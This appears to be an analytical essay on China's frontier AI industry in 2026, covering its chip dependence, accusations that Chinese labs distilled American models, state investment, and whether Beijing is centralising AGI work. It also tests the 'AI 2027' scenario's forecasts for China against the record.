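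Dependence on the same chip suppliers is more serious. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones for training, and one called them "less than H100". Frontier training therefore still relies on Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad. If the US government completely cut off access to those data centres, every Chinese developer would be affected at once. Alibaba and ByteDance could use the chips they own, but the start-ups would have much less to fall back on.

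Developers have more choice of chips for running finished models. J.P. Morgan's analysts thought DeepSeek's V4 had shown that Huawei's Ascend chips could serve a frontier-scale model, which would help all Chinese laboratories. MiniMax designed M4 around two domestic chips, Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. According to AlternativeTo's *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (2026), M4 moves most of its record of the conversation from the chip's scarce fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives.

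MiniMax reports that M4 on the 950DT produces three times as much text as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 when each user receives 100 tokens a second. The 950DT has half the memory of the GB300 and 13 percent of its computing power. Both the model and the chip differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gain. It also covers only running M4, not training it.

MiniMax has reduced its dependence on Nvidia by relying more on two Chinese competitors. One of them, Alibaba, is now MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, a rival in models and the designer of one of the chips that M4 is built for. MiniMax would find it hard to replace Alibaba as both shareholder and chip designer at once, though nothing suggests that Alibaba has abused its position.

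### Distillation from American models

All five developers may also have trained their models on the outputs of the same American models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Two days later, Anthropic made its own accusation against seven developers, including all five counted here.

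Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report published in November. In the same report, an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had closed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

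Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 380 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the text in a 40-trillion-token pre-training run. Long coding sessions could make the true figure several times larger, but still too small to replace pre-training. The exchanges could be very useful afterwards, when a developer teaches a base model to reason, write software or use tools. The accusations are therefore compatible with five separate base models that were later trained on outputs from some of the same models.

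The test results do not settle the question. On Terminal-Bench, which gives a model practical tasks to complete on a computer, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent in October, the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis measured. It scored only 34 percent on a similar test with scientific research tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. This pattern could appear if a developer trained its model to copy a stronger model's coding sessions, but also if it concentrated on coding because customers pay for it, or lacked the computing power to work on everything.

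If American companies managed to stop distillation, the next generation of Chinese models would provide better evidence of how much their developers had depended on it. A large, simultaneous slowdown at all the accused developers, without a new chip shortage, would suggest heavy dependence. ByteDance would be a useful comparison because its founder reportedly rejects distillation. Five Chinese models trained on Claude's answers might also share some of Claude's mistakes, and a user who checked one against another would not notice them.

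### Is Beijing centralising work on AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation makes the strongest case that China is moving towards a central effort. It describes AGI as a top priority within an increasingly centralised planning system, citing a series of official acts since 2018. In October of that year, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that scientists should venture into uncharted parts of AI. In 2020 the science ministry and the Beijing city government backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city's measures of May 2023 called for pooling computing power from several clouds and exploring new paths to AGI. By April 2025 Shanghai had a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

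These documents show that officials take general AI seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing cares only about practical applications. But their wording is less clear than English translations suggest, because 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI in the ambitious sense or simply general-purpose AI. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not name 通用人工智能 as a goal, and its interpretation of the 2025 "AI Plus" policy depends on treating targets for agents and intelligent devices as steps towards AGI.

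The companies also disagree about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Qian notes that the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot have also spoken of AGI as a long-term aim, but finds that most frontier developers concentrate on particular commercial uses. Laboratories in Shanghai defined AGI modestly to Graylin and colleagues, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and described it as one long-term goal among several.

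The argument for centralisation is weakest where it infers a shared organisation from a shared goal. Even if Beijing wants AGI in the strongest sense, we can't infer from that how many developers it wants. None of the five developers in the count is among the state institutes the Jamestown Foundation names. The foundation expected officials to set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Targets for computing and agents exist, including MIIT's goal for 2030, but there is no known target for the capability of frontier models.

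### Is there a central plan at all?

Qian answers that there isn't, and the exits and entries since 2023 fit that view well. 01.AI failed to keep up, and nobody rescued it. Xiaomi and Meituan entered the field without any visible invitation from Beijing.

Her own findings are more mixed than the phrase "free-for-all" suggests. She thinks the state may have coordinated a wave of developers that entered the filing system in mid-2023, and she calls the arrangement a hybrid of planning and markets. She also warns that rewards for filing may waste money while many local governments are short of it.

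The main weakness of her study is that its records end in November 2025, before Beijing began deciding which companies could import H200s, state investors put tens of billions of yuan into DeepSeek, and the reported restrictions on American capital began. The study therefore describes how the field developed better than who controls the scarce inputs now.

### State support for several rivals

The third interpretation is that the state backs several competing developers without choosing a winner. State investors own parts of at least four leading start-ups. Graylin and colleagues found that central and local governments were seeking more start-up equity, and that founders were resisting because state ownership can put off customers abroad.

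DeepSeek is the hardest developer to reconcile with this interpretation. Graylin and colleagues, writing for the Asia Society in 2026, call the company partially state-owned and say it has no conventional business model. They attribute its valuation to its reputation as a national champion and to an expectation that the state will fund its long-term success. If they are right, DeepSeek has a guarantee that its rivals lack.

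Calling DeepSeek "partially state-owned" is accurate but could easily mislead, since the state owned only about 5 percent even after the October round. The private investors who supplied most of the money may have been counting on state support, or may have thought that DeepSeek would do well. No public document commits the state to covering DeepSeek's losses.

A second difficulty is that the state investors may never have coordinated, so what looks like a strategy could be the sum of many separate investments. A deliberate policy of keeping several developers would probably survive a crisis, while an accidental spread of investments might not. If two of the start-ups ran out of money in the same year, Beijing's response would show whether it wanted to keep several developers.

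State support for several rival developers best explains the evidence from 2026 so far. The state has made new investments, which came too late to appear in Qian's records, and several competing base models have survived, which would be unexpected under a central AGI project. The evidence on chips fits this explanation less well, because the known H200 recipients are large platforms.

### Testing "AI 2027"

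*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, contains a forecast specific enough to check. In it, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise the country's AI research. Companies first have to share information, and by around mid-2027 the best researchers have joined a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company.

| Scenario for mid-2026 | Record by early December 2026 |
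|---|---|
| China's best company is about six months behind the American leader | Epoch AI put Chinese models about seven months behind in August |
| Chinese-made chips are about three years behind | Practitioners said about two generations, and one placed them below the H100, which dates from 2022 |
| AI companies must share information with one another | No such requirement is known |
| One group uses almost half of China's AI computing power | No developer is known to have a share close to this |
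| More than 80 percent of new chips go to one secure site | Several companies each received about 10,000 H200s |
| Researchers will eventually move to secure housing at the site | Travel limits and held passports, but no known relocation |

The scenario's estimate of a six-month gap between the two countries, made more than a year in advance, was close to Epoch AI's figure. The scenario also correctly predicted that a chip shortage would hold Chinese developers back.

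It was much less accurate about concentration. Half of China's official computing capacity in June 2026 would be about 1,090 EFLOPS, roughly twice Hebei province's total. Buying that much capacity in H100-class chips at $30,000 each would cost DeepSeek about $33 billion for the chips alone, twice its October round. The 60,000 chips then running at the Zhengzhou cluster would make up less than 3 percent of the national total, even if each were as fast as an H100.

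The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Officials reportedly control the travel of leading researchers, and from mid-2026 they discussed keeping the best models in China, which would fit the scenario. Yet Moonshot published the weights of its strongest model in November, and the October draft on exports would let developers keep publishing weights under a licence granted almost automatically. A government preparing a secret national project would be unlikely to make publication this easy.

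A merger could also begin quietly, with companies still selling old products while their researchers work together on something new. That seems unlikely for now, because MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba all launched new flagship models between October and early December, and MiniMax says it is working on M4.1. The full merger in the scenario could still happen by its mid-2027 date, but the first step, compulsory sharing between companies, is already several months late.
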